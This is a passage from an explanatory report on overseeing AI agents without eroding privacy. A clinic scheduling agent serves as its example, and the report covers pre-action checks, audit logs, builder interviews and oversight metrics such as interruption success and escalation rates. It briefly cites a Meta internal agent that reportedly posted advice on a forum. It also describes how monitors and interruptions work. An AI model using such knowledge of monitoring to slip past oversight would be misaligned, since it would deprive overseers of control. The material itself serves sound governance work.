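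Constraining an agent still involves some surveillance. To stop an agent from combining two pieces of information, the software has to record that the agent has seen both. That record contains much less than a full transcript, so the privacy argument for constraint mostly holds.

Designers can resolve much of the conflict by deciding how to handle each rule separately. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) suggests checking a rule before the agent acts when the harm would be hard to undo and the software has the facts it needs. *Beyond Task Success* assigns some other rules to later audits, if the evidence will still exist, or to decisions made before deployment.

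| Clinic's rule | When to apply it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Messages go only to the number in the patient's file | Before each message | Software can compare the numbers, and nobody can unsend a text |
| Messages are polite and clear | In a later review of a sample | Software can't judge this reliably, and the clinic can apologise |
| The provider doesn't train models on patients' messages | When choosing a provider and signing the contract | The clinic can't observe it while the agent runs |

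Those who want to collect little point out that once a record exists, it can be stolen, demanded in court or used to rank employees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that detailed traces often help developers, while the person whose account or booking changed gets no equivalent record. A short receipt with the change and a contact number could be more useful to Maria than a transcript she never sees.

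Nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will need. Xu and colleagues retested their shared traces with an independently written repair program. The program produced correct output in all 42 faulty runs when the traces used pseudonyms, but in only 39 when they used comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the comparison-fact version kept an error message but omitted the setting needed to locate the fault. A clinic that wants a short log should therefore test it by planting some mistakes and asking someone who didn't design the log to find them.

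Srikumar and Nguyen recommend scaling oversight to risk. They say companies now decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and they compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. Partnership on AI says the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the system allows the agent to do.

This approach fails if somebody underestimates the risk. Meta's internal agent reportedly only posted advice on a forum, which most companies would probably have considered low-risk. The World Economic Forum points out that many agents may share one model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. And the company that assigns the risk levels may not be the one that suffers from a mistake.

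Scaling oversight to risk is still the most convincing of the four positions, because it can be combined with the other three. The clinic can restrict irreversible actions, keep short records of routine ones and monitor the most dangerous work closely. Even the lowest level of oversight needs a basic log and an occasional random review. The clinic should also reassess the risk whenever the agent gets a new tool. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents used.

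### What builders say about these choices

People who build agents disagree about what others should be able to see. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating agents and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five worked in areas such as design or product management.

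Some participants wanted visibility mainly for developers. One wanted to know at every moment what information an agent was using, because that information could introduce a mistake. Another thought it was too early to show users much of this. For users, participants suggested simple summaries and clear statements of what a system can't do. Participants working under strict compliance rules wanted to trace how an agent had used data and reached its answer.

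Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. Details that help a developer find a fault may overwhelm a user, while a summary that suits a user may leave out what an auditor needs. At the clinic, the receptionist, the software supplier and the auditor could use different views of the same log, so meeting their different needs doesn't require three full copies of patients' messages.

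The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant said that visibility is essential for long-term trust, but that customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about visibility when something goes wrong. By then, the log may not include a record of the failure they need to investigate. This is a good reason to set minimum requirements for visibility before deployment, even though nobody is asking for them yet.

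The study groups these needs under developers, users and people responsible for governance. It has no category for patients such as Maria, although one participant wanted developers to explain whom a system affects. The sample is small and comes from a single organisation, so it can't show how common these opinions are. The interviews also record what people thought about visibility, not how well their systems provided it.

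### Measuring oversight and privacy together

An approval button doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and how well the system recovers. Qi and colleagues include three measures that the clinic could calculate:

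- Decision coverage rate: the share of the agent's actions that have complete traces.
- Interruption success rate: the share of attempts to interrupt the agent that succeed.
- Alert-to-intervention latency: the time between an alert and somebody's intervention.

Decision coverage and the interruption success rate can mislead without more detail. If 940 of 1,000 actions have complete traces, decision coverage is 94%, but that would be poor if the other 60 actions were all payments. The clinic should therefore calculate coverage separately for each type of action. It also has to define a successful interruption. If the agent stops in 48 of 50 drills but leaves appointments half-moved in ten of those 48, the success rate is 96% if any stop counts, and 76% if the work has to be left in a safe state.

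Designers should also count unnecessary interventions against a guardrail. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors just before an agent takes an irreversible action. The supervisor sees the task, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far, and may replace only one action per run. The test penalises the supervisor for allowing a mistake and for disrupting an agent that would have succeeded.

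*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests two related measures for everyday use. The false-deny rate shows how often the system blocks actions it should have allowed. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to a person. The clinic would aim to keep this rate within a range, because important actions go through without review if it is too low and reviewers get tired if it is too high.

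Designs with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its tasks and the other for 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

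If the clinic tracked only measures of oversight, it could improve several of them by recording more and letting more people read the records. It therefore needs to track a privacy measure alongside each oversight measure.

| Oversight measure | How someone could improve it at patients' expense | Privacy measure to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage rate | Copy full messages into every trace | Number of people identifiable from the log, and how long it lasts |
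| Share of mistakes the clinic can reconstruct | Add names and diagnoses | Share of people an attacker can identify from the same log |
| Alert-to-intervention latency | Let more staff read messages live | Number of people and companies with access to the text |
| Interruption success rate | Open patients' records during every stop | Number of patient records opened per stop, ideally zero |
| Escalation rate | Show whole patient files to the receptionist | Number of personal details shown per approval |

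Qi and colleagues also recommend testing how accurately an attacker can infer private facts from what an agent reveals. The test should give the attacker some outside knowledge, like the record counts in Xu and colleagues' study. For example, a neighbour who knows that Maria rescheduled three times in March might recognise her in the clinic's log even if it contains only patient codes.
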